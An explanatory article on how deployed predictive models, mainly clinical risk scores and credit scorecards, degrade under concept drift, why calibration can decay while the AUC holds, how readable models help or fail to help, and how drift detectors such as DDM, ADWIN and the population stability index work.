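# Concept Drift and the Interpretability of Predictive Models in Deployment

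## What drift and interpretability mean for a deployed predictive model

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses the recorded features of a case to estimate an outcome nobody knows yet. The outcome might be whether a patient will die within 30 days of surgery, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how many units a shop will sell next week. Organisations often fit such a model once and then use it for months or years, while patients, fraudsters and shoppers change. Drift is change over time in the data to which a model applies. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow how a model gets from features to prediction.

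Three questions connect drift and interpretability in deployed models. How can a model become wrong while the software around it keeps running normally? Does a model that people can read help them detect drift and correct for it? Do readable models stay accurate in use for more or less time than complex ones?

### The life of a predictive model

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a British score for adults facing non-cardiac surgery, was developed in the usual way. According to *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024), its developers had records of over 16,000 patients from many hospitals. The records included six facts known before each operation and whether the patient was alive 30 days later. The developers used these to fit a formula for the risk of death, then tested it on a separate validation group, whose patients it ranked well by risk. Clinicians could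 then enter the six facts for a new patient and read off a risk.

During training, both the features, X, and the outcome, Y, are on file. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) explains that when the model is in use, X is known but Y is not. The outcome arrives later, or never. For SORT the wait is 30 days, and for a loan it can be years. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls this wait the verification delay and notes that when it is long, tracking a model's errors as they happen is impractical.

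Before deployment, developers commonly hold out part of their records, fit the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the held-out part. This catches overfitting, in which a model reproduces the noise in its training records and does badly on fresh ones. But the held-out records come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, so a good result is no evidence of how the model will do on next year's patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that development and internal validation target exactly the same population. If nobody updates the parameters after deployment, the model is frozen and will keep applying the old relation between features and outcome for as long as people use it.

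### Drift and its kinds

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors, and the split can go either way:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of cases that arrive. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a case with given features, which is what most predictive models estimate. P(Y) is the overall rate of the outcome, and P(X|Y) describes the features of cases with and without the outcome. Drift between times t and u means that the joint distribution P(X,Y) at time t differs from that at time u.

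Gama and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of drift with a reader of property news whose software sorts articles into relevant and irrelevant. The reader is looking for a flat, so articles about homes to live in are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. A new editor then changes the writing style, but the same subjects remain relevant. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Next, a crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday homes, while the style and the reader's interests stay the same. This is label shift, in which the outcome rate P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Finally, the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, so articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about homes to live in become irrelevant. This is concept drift, a change in P(Y|X). The same kinds of change affect models built on recorded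 features. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) includes the examples of a business whose customer demographics change (covariate shift) and a change in tax law that alters which taxpayers count as compliant (concept drift).

These kinds overlap more than their names suggest. Webb and colleagues observe that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too, and label shift in general changes P(Y|X). For a yes-or-no outcome Bayes' rule gives

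odds of the outcome given X = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

Under label shift, the proportion of cases in each class changes but the distribution of features within each class does not, so the odds of every case change by the same factor. Suppose a disease falls from 10% of patients to 5%. The overall odds drop from 1/9 to 1/19, and a patient whose features used to imply a risk of 20% now has a risk of about 10.6%. Label shift is therefore an especially simple form of concept drift. Drift that moves all risks up or down together is level drift, and an analyst can correct it by changing only the model's intercept.

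Structural drift changes the relative weight of the predictors, so a single correction applied to every prediction can't fix it. Webb and colleagues give a useful example, though for a different purpose. A factory makes two products in equal quantities, and 10% of each are defective. It then halves the defect rate of one product. The mix of products stays the same, so P(X) doesn't change. The overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, but lowering every prediction to 7.5% would be wrong for both products, whose actual rates are now 5% and 10%.

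The kind of drift also depends on what the records contain. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) consider a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes and nobody recorded severity, the association between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as it did before. For a model with treatment as its only feature, this is concept drift. Had the hospital recorded severity, the same event would have been covariate shift, because the chance of recovery for each combination of severity and treatment stayed the same. Barboza and colleagues conclude that defining drift by P(X,Y) alone hides what has changed, and propose classifying it by its causal mechanism. This is attractive in principle, but it requires knowledge of causes that the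 operator of a credit score or a demand forecast may not have.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Strictly, concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), but many authors use the term for all drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, adopted the broad usage because a growing number of publications had done so, and Barboza and colleagues report that most definitions are still broad. To separate the two, authors often say "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in P(X). According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some reserve "concept drift" for slow change and call abrupt change "concept shift". "Prior probability shift" also has conflicting definitions. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define it as a change in P(Y), while Webb and colleagues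 list it as another name for a change in P(Y|X).

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift occurs when, for example, a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, so the same reading now means something different. In gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist while the new one applies to a growing share of cases, as when a reader of property news keeps returning to flats before settling on holiday homes. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single relation changes continuously, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as the seasons do. The sensible response depends on the pattern. A model that is wrong in July may be right again in December, so it is worth keeping. Webb and colleagues describe Cyber Monday, the American day of online discounts, as a "blip". A system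 that adapts to that day's sales and fails to restore the old model will be wrong about ordinary days.

Drift can affect only some cases. When criminals invent a new form of fraud, the probability of fraud changes for transactions that resemble it but may stay the same for the rest. Webb and colleagues call this subconcept drift. An average over all transactions can easily hide it.

### Discrimination and calibration

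Drift does harm by making predictions worse, and a risk prediction can be bad in two different ways. The first is poor discrimination. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SORT had an AUC of 0.91 in its validation group, so the patient who died had the higher score in, on average, 91 of 100 such pairs.

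A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. A common check is to sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and plot each group's average prediction against the share of the group that had the outcome. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* applies this check to hospital readmissions.

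Two numbers summarise the plot. Let p be the model's predicted probability, and let logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The calibration model, given in this form by *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, is

logit P(Y=1) = a + b · logit(p)

An analyst fits the intercept a and slope b to cases whose outcomes have arrived. If a = 0 and b = 1, the predicted log-odds need no adjustment. When b is 1, a negative a means that the model overestimates risk at every level of risk, and a positive a means that it underestimates it. When b is not 1, a alone no longer measures the average error, so analysts often estimate it again with b held at 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 95% corresponds to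 a true risk of about 81%, and a prediction of 5% to one of about 19%.

A model can lose calibration while its discrimination stays the same, as in the example of the disease that fell from 10% to 5% of patients. The AUC does not change, because it compares patients who have the disease with patients who do not, and label shift leaves the features of both groups as they were. But if the frozen model was perfectly calibrated before the shift, it now predicts a 20% risk for patients whose true risk is 10.6%. The calibration model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −0.75. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, developed a similar but larger error. Bedford and colleagues describe how patients and practice drifted from those it was built on, until predicted mortality was more than double the observed figure. Adding a constant to the log-odds, the simplest form of recalibration, removes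 an error that is the same for every patient on that scale.

The example also shows why the calibration slope can mislead: it can be exactly 1 even when the predicted risk is wrong for every patient. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

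Even a and b together are a coarse check. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of calibration, and the intercept and slope can establish only the second. A model can satisfy both and still overestimate risk in one group of patients while underestimating it in another, as subconcept drift would cause it to do. Researchers nevertheless report discrimination more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed that the disease had become half as common.

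### Transparent and opaque models

A transparent model is one whose full computation a person can read. SORT is an example, since it is a logistic regression with six predictors. A logistic regression with k features has the form

logit P(Y=1|X) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each coefficient β is the change in the log-odds when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If the coefficient for emergency surgery were 0.7, an emergency would roughly double the odds of death, and a surgeon could judge whether that seems right. The intercept β₀ sets the general level of the predictions, so correcting level drift takes only a new β₀. A scorecard, common in credit, is much the same model with the coefficients rounded to points that a clerk can add up.

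An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

logit P(Y=1|X) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The contribution of age, f₁, might be flat up to 50 and then rise steeply. A reader now needs a plot instead of a single number to understand it, but the prediction is still a sum of separate contributions.

An opaque model is too large or too complex to read directly. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, so the effect of one feature depends on many others. People therefore use post hoc explanations, which summarise a model's behaviour after training. Some, such as Shapley attributions, assign each feature a share of the prediction. Others fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and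 Data Drift* (Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli, 2025) reproduces an example in which a random forest gives a patient a 73% probability of diabetes and a local linear model accounts for 92% of the variation in the forest's outputs around that patient. This is a good fit, but the linear model only approximates the forest's outputs and doesn't show how the forest computes them.

Pelosi and colleagues define interpretability as a degree of human understanding, and there is no sharp boundary between transparent and opaque models. A logistic regression with 300 correlated features has the form shown above, and anybody can print its coefficients, but they are hard to interpret. Each one refers to a change in one feature while the other 299 stay fixed, and if the features move together, no real case may ever change in that way. Two features that measure nearly the same thing can even receive large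 weights of opposite sign. Similarly, a decision tree is easy to read with five branches but not with five thousand. A model's family therefore reveals little about how interpretable it is, and a comparison of transparent with opaque models depends a good deal on how large the transparent ones were.

### Three meanings of "stability"

In discussions of drift, "stable" is often used as praise for a model, but it can refer to three different properties. The most important for users is stable performance, which means that discrimination and calibration hold up over the years. Stable parameters are a property of the fitting procedure, and mean that refitting the model (estimating it again on newer data) produces similar coefficients or trees. Explanations are stable if the reasons given for a prediction stay similar across time periods or across runs of the explanation method.

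Stability in a model's parameters, performance or explanations does not guarantee stability in the others. A frozen model's parameters stay constant, but its performance can still collapse. Parameters can also change when predictions barely do. If a model uses blood pressure readings from a patient's two arms as separate features, one fit may give them weights of 0.6 and 0 and the next 0.3 and 0.3, with almost identical predictions. Explanations can vary even for the same model and the same patient, because some post hoc methods generate random variants of a case and can return different attributions each time. A frozen model's average attributions can also shift merely because older patients have started to arrive. An analyst who sees coefficients or attributions change from last year's therefore has to rule out several other causes before attributing the difference to a change in P(Y|X).

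## How a deployed model can fail without an alarm

Software reports an error when a required field is empty, a value is out of range or a server stops responding. None of these checks compares a prediction with what later happened, so a model can keep producing plausible probabilities for years after they have stopped being accurate. Some drift is noticeable even without such a comparison. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, after which its operators temporarily switched it off. The failures described below cause no such surge in alerts.

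### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The verification delay, which is the time between a prediction and the recording of its outcome, varies widely even within one organisation. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in use at a Russian healthcare organisation and listed how long each outcome took to reach the records. Transfers to intensive care took 1 to 3 days, sepsis diagnoses 3 to 14 days, and confirmed diagnoses from specialist clinics two to eight weeks. If conditions change at a clinic that sees 100 patients a week and waits eight weeks for each outcome, the model will have made 800 predictions under the new conditions before the clinic can check the first one.

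The true outcome of some cases is never recorded. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so it can check its model only on the applicants it accepted. If the people it rejects become safer borrowers, the lender can't learn this from its own records. Similarly, a fraud that nobody notices stays in the records as a legitimate payment.

A model may also be out of date on the day it goes into use. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, consider a developer who pools five years of records during which the outcome becomes steadily more common. The fitted model is calibrated to the middle of that period, about two and a half years before the records end. They add that models are rarely updated, and that updates tend to come at arbitrary times, often long after development. EuroSCORE, a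 risk score for heart surgery, had no successor for about 13 years.

### Calibration that decays while the AUC holds

Suppose a model gives 800 patients a risk of 5% and another 200 a risk of 20%. If it is right, 40 events will occur in each group, 80 in all. Then treatment improves and the odds of the event halve for everybody. The odds fall from 1/19 to 1/38 in the low-risk group, a risk of 2.6%, and from 1/4 to 1/8 in the high-risk group, a risk of 11.1%. About 43 events now occur, but the model has not been updated and still predicts 80, so it overpredicts by a factor of 1.87.

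The AUC barely moves. With only two possible scores many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. Before the change, 50% of patients with the event were in the high-risk group and 82.6% of those without it were in the low-risk group:

AUC = 0.5 × 0.826 + ½ (0.5 × 0.174 + 0.5 × 0.826) = 0.663

Afterwards the two percentages are 52% and 81.4%, and the AUC is 0.667. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved slightly. A check on the inputs would find no change, because the same kinds of patients are arriving in the same proportions. Once someone notices the error, lowering the intercept by log 2 (about 0.69) would correct every prediction.

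Small numbers delay detection. Among the first 100 patients, the model predicts eight events and about four occur. If the model were perfectly calibrated, four or fewer would occur about 8% of the time, so an analyst might reasonably wait for more data. Meanwhile, a hospital that gives extra monitoring to every patient with a predicted risk above 15% keeps giving it to all 200 high-risk patients, although their actual risk is now 11.1%.

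EuroSCORE went wrong in a similar way on a national scale. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, analysed 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period in-hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. They report that the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, which means that EuroSCORE went from predicting about a third too many deaths to predicting about 2.7 times as many as occurred. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

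According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the predictions rose because patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, and possibly because surgeons had become more willing to operate as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. A rising average score therefore looked like the correct response to a sicker population. Only a comparison with deaths could show that the risk for a given kind of patient was falling faster than the mix of patients was worsening. The gap between predicted and actual mortality continued to grow. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 2002 to 2016, reports that among patients aged 70 to 79 the mean score rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

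Hospitals and regulators also use such scores to judge surgical units. Because the national ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.37, a unit whose patients died at twice the national rate for their level of risk would still have had about a quarter fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted.

A large calibration error is not by itself evidence of drift. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that, in every year from 2019 to 2025, deaths at a Latin American heart centre were between 1.89 and 4.33 times the number EuroSCORE II predicted, with no significant trend. The model fitted the centre badly from the first year measured.

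### Errors that cancel across subgroups

Overall calibration can also look perfect while the predictions are wrong for everybody. Suppose that half of each risk group in the same 1,000 patients are men and half are women. The risk for men then rises from 5% to 7% and from 20% to 28%, while the risk for women falls by the same amounts, to 3% and 12%. Each risk group still has 40 events, so the calibration intercept remains 0, the slope remains 1, every point on the calibration plot stays on the diagonal, and the AUC remains 0.663. An analyst will find the error only by calculating calibration for men and women separately.

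Such exact cancellation is contrived, but overall accuracy can partly hide a large drop in one group without any coincidence. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. If a tenth of the patients account for the whole difference, accuracy for that tenth is 20 points lower, yet the two-point overall drop may not seem worth investigating.

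Davis and colleagues studied whether drift affected some groups of patients more than others in 1.74 million surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They fitted random forests to records from 2013 and checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. For predictions of pneumonia after surgery, calibration stayed stable among women but deteriorated among men. Because more than 90% of the cases involved men, the problem could still show up in the overall figures. If only the predictions for women had deteriorated, the stable results for men would have hidden the change.

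The same pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Davis and colleagues also ran a version that they recalibrated whenever calibration in the whole population worsened, which happened four times. This improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them. The study was exploratory, did not correct for its many comparisons, and did not find errors that cancelled out exactly. It does show that an organisation can respond to every alarm about its population average and still miss a gap between groups.

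### Records that stay valid while their meaning changes

A model's predictions depend on how people produce its inputs, such as codes, measurements and ticked boxes. On 1 October 2015, American healthcare replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with a much larger set, ICD-10. If a feature counts occurrences of an old code and nobody maps it to its replacements, it reads zero for every new patient, which is a valid value. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) tracked a neural network trained on records up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its AUC declined gradually and then dropped quickly between October and December 2015. The timing suggests that the new codes caused the drop, which anyone with the outcomes could have seen, but the records themselves would not have triggered a software error.

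The meaning of a data field can change while its format stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from roughly 0 to 20% between clinicians, because some asked about it more thoroughly than others and they disagreed about what counted. A change of staff could produce the same difference within one hospital over time. Improved measurement can also make predictions worse, because the model's weights fit the older, cruder measurements. Jenkins and colleagues cite an investigation in which a change of measurement procedure caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

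Missing data are more dangerous still when software fills the gap with a normal value. T-MACS, a decision aid in use across Greater Manchester for emergency patients with chest pain, makes the effect easy to calculate. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, print its equation:

logit(p) = −4.766 + 1.713 (signs of poor blood supply on the ECG) + 0.847 (worsening angina) + 0.607 (pain spreading to the right arm) + 1.417 (pain with vomiting) + 2.058 (visible sweating) + 1.208 (low blood pressure) + 0.089 × troponin

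Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Every other feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A patient who is visibly sweating and has a troponin result of 5 gets a calculated risk of 9.4%. If a redesigned form drops the question about sweating and the software enters 0, every value in the record is still valid, but the same patient's calculated risk falls to 1.3%. T-MACS classes anyone below 2% as very low risk and suitable for immediate discharge, so the change to the form could send this patient home.

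Changes in how staff record outcomes can also make a model look worse or better than it is. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found shifts in calibration for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers identified from discharge codes. They suspected that coding practice had changed, because codes are more vulnerable to policy changes than the laboratory values they used to identify kidney injury. They did not test this. If they are right, some of the apparent decay came from changes in coding rather than from the model.

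### Four clinical systems after deployment

Kopanitsa's study is relevant to both calibration and recording because it tracked the four systems' performance and the state of their input data for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the systems' parameters or decision thresholds. The table compares results before deployment, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

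| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the deterioration and sepsis models, calibration clearly declined before discrimination. Their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 within six months, while their AUCs fell by only 0.01, which is within sampling error. The scan-based model did not follow this pattern: its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest AUC loss of the four models, while its slope stayed closest to 1. Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration loss "consistently preceded and exceeded discrimination loss" is therefore too strong. The sizes of the two losses are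 also hard to compare, because calibration slope and AUC are on different scales.

Even the direction of the calibration error is unclear, because the description of the methods does not specify how Kopanitsa estimated the intercept. The deterioration model ended with an intercept of −0.36 and a slope of 0.71. If Kopanitsa estimated the two together, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to a true risk of about 8%, and the model underestimated the risk of most patients. If the intercept comes from a fit with the slope held at 1, the model overestimated risk on average.

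Kopanitsa also found that calibration was more closely associated with workflow signals, such as missing inputs and late data, than with changes in the patient population. In regressions on the calibration slope, the standardised coefficient for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for changes in demographics. In the two systems with the most missing data, the gaps grew mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation, which are the inputs most sensitive to how a ward organises its work.

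These associations are plausible, but they are weak evidence about causes. Monthly figures for four systems over at most two years give fewer than 100 data points, and two quantities that both worsen over time will often correlate. The populations also hardly changed, so population signals could explain little. The outcome rate for the deterioration model, for instance, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. The result might well have been the reverse in British and Irish heart surgery, where mortality fell by a third. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because the data are restricted and the systems are anonymous. Kopanitsa warns against reading it as a definitive evaluation. The analysis is still good evidence that missing and late inputs deserve monitoring, partly because an operator can see them without waiting for outcomes.

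### Predictions that change the outcomes

People act on predictions, and their actions affect the outcomes that analysts later use to judge the model. Suppose the original model is right about the 1,000 patients, and doctors use it to choose the 200 high-risk patients for a treatment that halves their risk, so 20 of them have the event instead of 40. The model now appears to overpredict, with 80 events expected and 60 observed across all 1,000 patients, and its AUC falls from 0.663 to 0.571. It appears to have deteriorated by both measures because doctors used it to prevent 20 events.

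If doctors instead respond to a high score by withholding a useful treatment, and the risk in the high-risk group rises from 20% to 30%, 20 more events occur and the AUC rises to 0.722. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) also concludes, from a formal analysis of this possibility, that a model can do harm while its discrimination holds up after deployment, and that worse discrimination may be a sign of benefit.

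In this example, a calibration check would reveal the extra events, because the model predicts a rate of 20% and the actual rate is 30%. But if an analyst refits the model to the new data, it will predict 30%, and the check will find no error for as long as doctors keep withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, and when the hospital retrains the model, predicted survival for similar patients falls further.

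A model in use can also alter its own inputs. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* points out that staff are far more likely to record a model's predictors once they have the model. Before the model was introduced, a missing test may have meant that the doctor wasn't worried. Once staff order the test for everyone, a missing test no longer means that, and a model that relied on the old pattern will be wrong.

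An analyst cannot distinguish the effects of acting on a model's predictions from ordinary drift using outcome data alone. If the model predicted 80 events and 60 occurred, treatment guided by the score could be working, or the disease could have become milder. To find out, the analyst needs to know which patients received different care because of their score, and what happened to similar patients whose care did not change.

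### Where transparency makes a difference

Being able to read a model does not make outcomes arrive sooner, reveal whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, or prevent level drift. The EuroSCORE in the British and Irish figures was a logistic regression with published coefficients, and its overprediction grew for a decade. The coefficients could not show that fewer patients were dying. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same failure in models for kidney injury fitted to American veterans' records from 2003. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated risk up to 2012, while their AUCs stayed around 0.75.

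Transparency helps somewhat in detecting errors that differ between groups. If a short formula has no term for sex or anything closely related to it, a reader can see that it gives men and women with otherwise identical features the same risk, and may think to check its accuracy for each sex separately. But that check requires outcome data for both, and the operator of a random forest can do it just as well.

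The advantage of an interpretable model is clearest when the way a feature is recorded changes. Anyone can work out from the T-MACS equation alone that losing the sweating field divides a sweating patient's predicted odds by about 7.8, whatever the patient's other features. The operator of an opaque model can blank the field and rerun the model, but one trial is not enough because the effect may differ between patients. Neither operator will check the effect without knowing that the form has changed. Such changes are easier to track for a model with seven inputs than for one with several hundred, although that benefit comes from the model's small size.

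Feedback depends on how people act on a prediction, and they may act differently when they can read the model. A doctor who sees that a low score rests on one blank field can disregard the score. But a loan applicant who can read a scorecard may change the answers that earn points without becoming any more likely to repay, which would weaken the relation between answers and repayment that the scorecard relies on.

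## What drift tests can detect with and without outcome labels

Most drift detectors ignore a model's coefficients or trees and use only its inputs, its outputs and, where outcomes have arrived, its errors. They work equally well on a scorecard and a neural network, so a readable model helps with drift only if reading it reveals something these tests would miss or find later. What a test can detect depends mainly on whether it uses outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels.

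### Tests that use outcomes

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which follows a classifier's error rate. After i cases with known outcomes, let pᵢ be the share that the model got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and compares each new value with them:

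- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM starts storing new cases when it issues a warning. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, DDM fits a new model to only the stored cases. If the error rate falls back, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model got 100 of its first 1,000 cases wrong and this was its best point, so p_min is 0.10 and s_min is about 0.0095. If the true error rate then jumps to 20%, DDM will typically give a warning after about 105 more cases and declare drift after about 240. If the same jump came after 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, DDM would take about 640 cases to declare drift, because it averages over every case since it started and the earlier cases dilute the new errors.

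Gama, Medas and their co-authors tested DDM on two and a half years of half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market. The task was to predict how the price would compare with its average over the previous 24 hours. For the final day, a decision tree fitted to all earlier records had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 12.5% for a tree fitted to the last year's records and 10.4% for one fitted to the last 3,836 records, which DDM selected. DDM's selection equalled the best of 134 training periods that the researchers tried with hindsight. But nobody knew whether or when the market had drifted, so the experiment is better evidence that DDM chooses useful training data than that it dates drift correctly.

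Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which lets the data determine how far back to look. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction. When a new value arrives, it considers every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their means. If the means differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest values and checks again, until no cut shows a difference. In the simplest version the threshold is

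ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerated rate of false alarms. With δ at 5% and 1,000 old cases, this version needs about 1,600 new cases to detect a jump in errors from 10% to 20%, far more than DDM. But Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its rates of false alarms and missed changes, and a refinement that uses the variance of the errors needs fewer cases. A long record of good performance also helps ADWIN, although it hinders DDM. With 10,000 old cases, ADWIN needs only about 730 new ones, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

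The error rate is often the wrong measure to monitor for a risk model. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients had predicted risks of 5% or 20%, and their odds of the event then halved. If the software treats only risks above 50% as predictions of the event, it predicts no event for anyone, and its error rate equals the event rate, which falls from 8% to 4.3%. DDM reacts only to rising error rates, so it would record a new minimum and raise no alarm, although the model now predicts nearly twice as many events as occur. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving ADWIN the difference between each outcome and its predicted risk, because the average difference moves from 0 to −0.037.

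### Tests on inputs and scores

When outcomes arrive late, analysts compare the features of new cases, or the model's scores, with those in the development data. For a numeric feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of cases at or below each value in the old and new data, and finds the largest gap. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. A model with 20 features needs 20 tests, which at the usual 5% level would raise one false alarm on average. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.25% to count as evidence of drift.

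Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. If young patients used to have low blood pressure and old patients high, and the pattern then reverses, the distributions of age and blood pressure can each stay exactly the same. A classifier test can detect the reversal. The analyst marks earlier cases 0 and new cases 1, trains a second model on half of them to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If each half contains equal numbers of earlier and new cases and nothing has changed, the second model's expected accuracy is 50%. It would get 530 or more of 1,000 cases right about 3% of the time.

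Rabanser and his co-authors compared such tests on two collections of small images with simulated shifts. Tests on the outputs of a trained classifier performed best, probably because ten or so outputs are easier to compare than thousands of pixels. Testing outputs offers less advantage for a credit score with 15 inputs, and it misses any change in the inputs that leaves the outputs unchanged.

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

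PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of customers in band j when the bank built its scorecard and Pⱼ is the share now. Suppose that 50% of customers were in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

(−0.1) ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 × ln(0.3/0.3) + (0.1) ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. The bank would therefore take no action, even though its high-risk band has grown by half.

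These cut-offs have little statistical basis. du Pisanie and colleagues credit them to Lewis, while *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) cites Siddiqi (2006). *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that people use them without considering the rates of false alarms or missed changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) calls them arbitrary and shows that they lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when samples are large.

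Even without real change, the PSI varies by chance, and the amount depends on the sample size. In that case, m × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of new customers and k is the number of bands. With ten bands and 100 new customers, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With 100,000 new customers, its average is about 0.0001, so chance could not plausibly explain a reading of 0.063.

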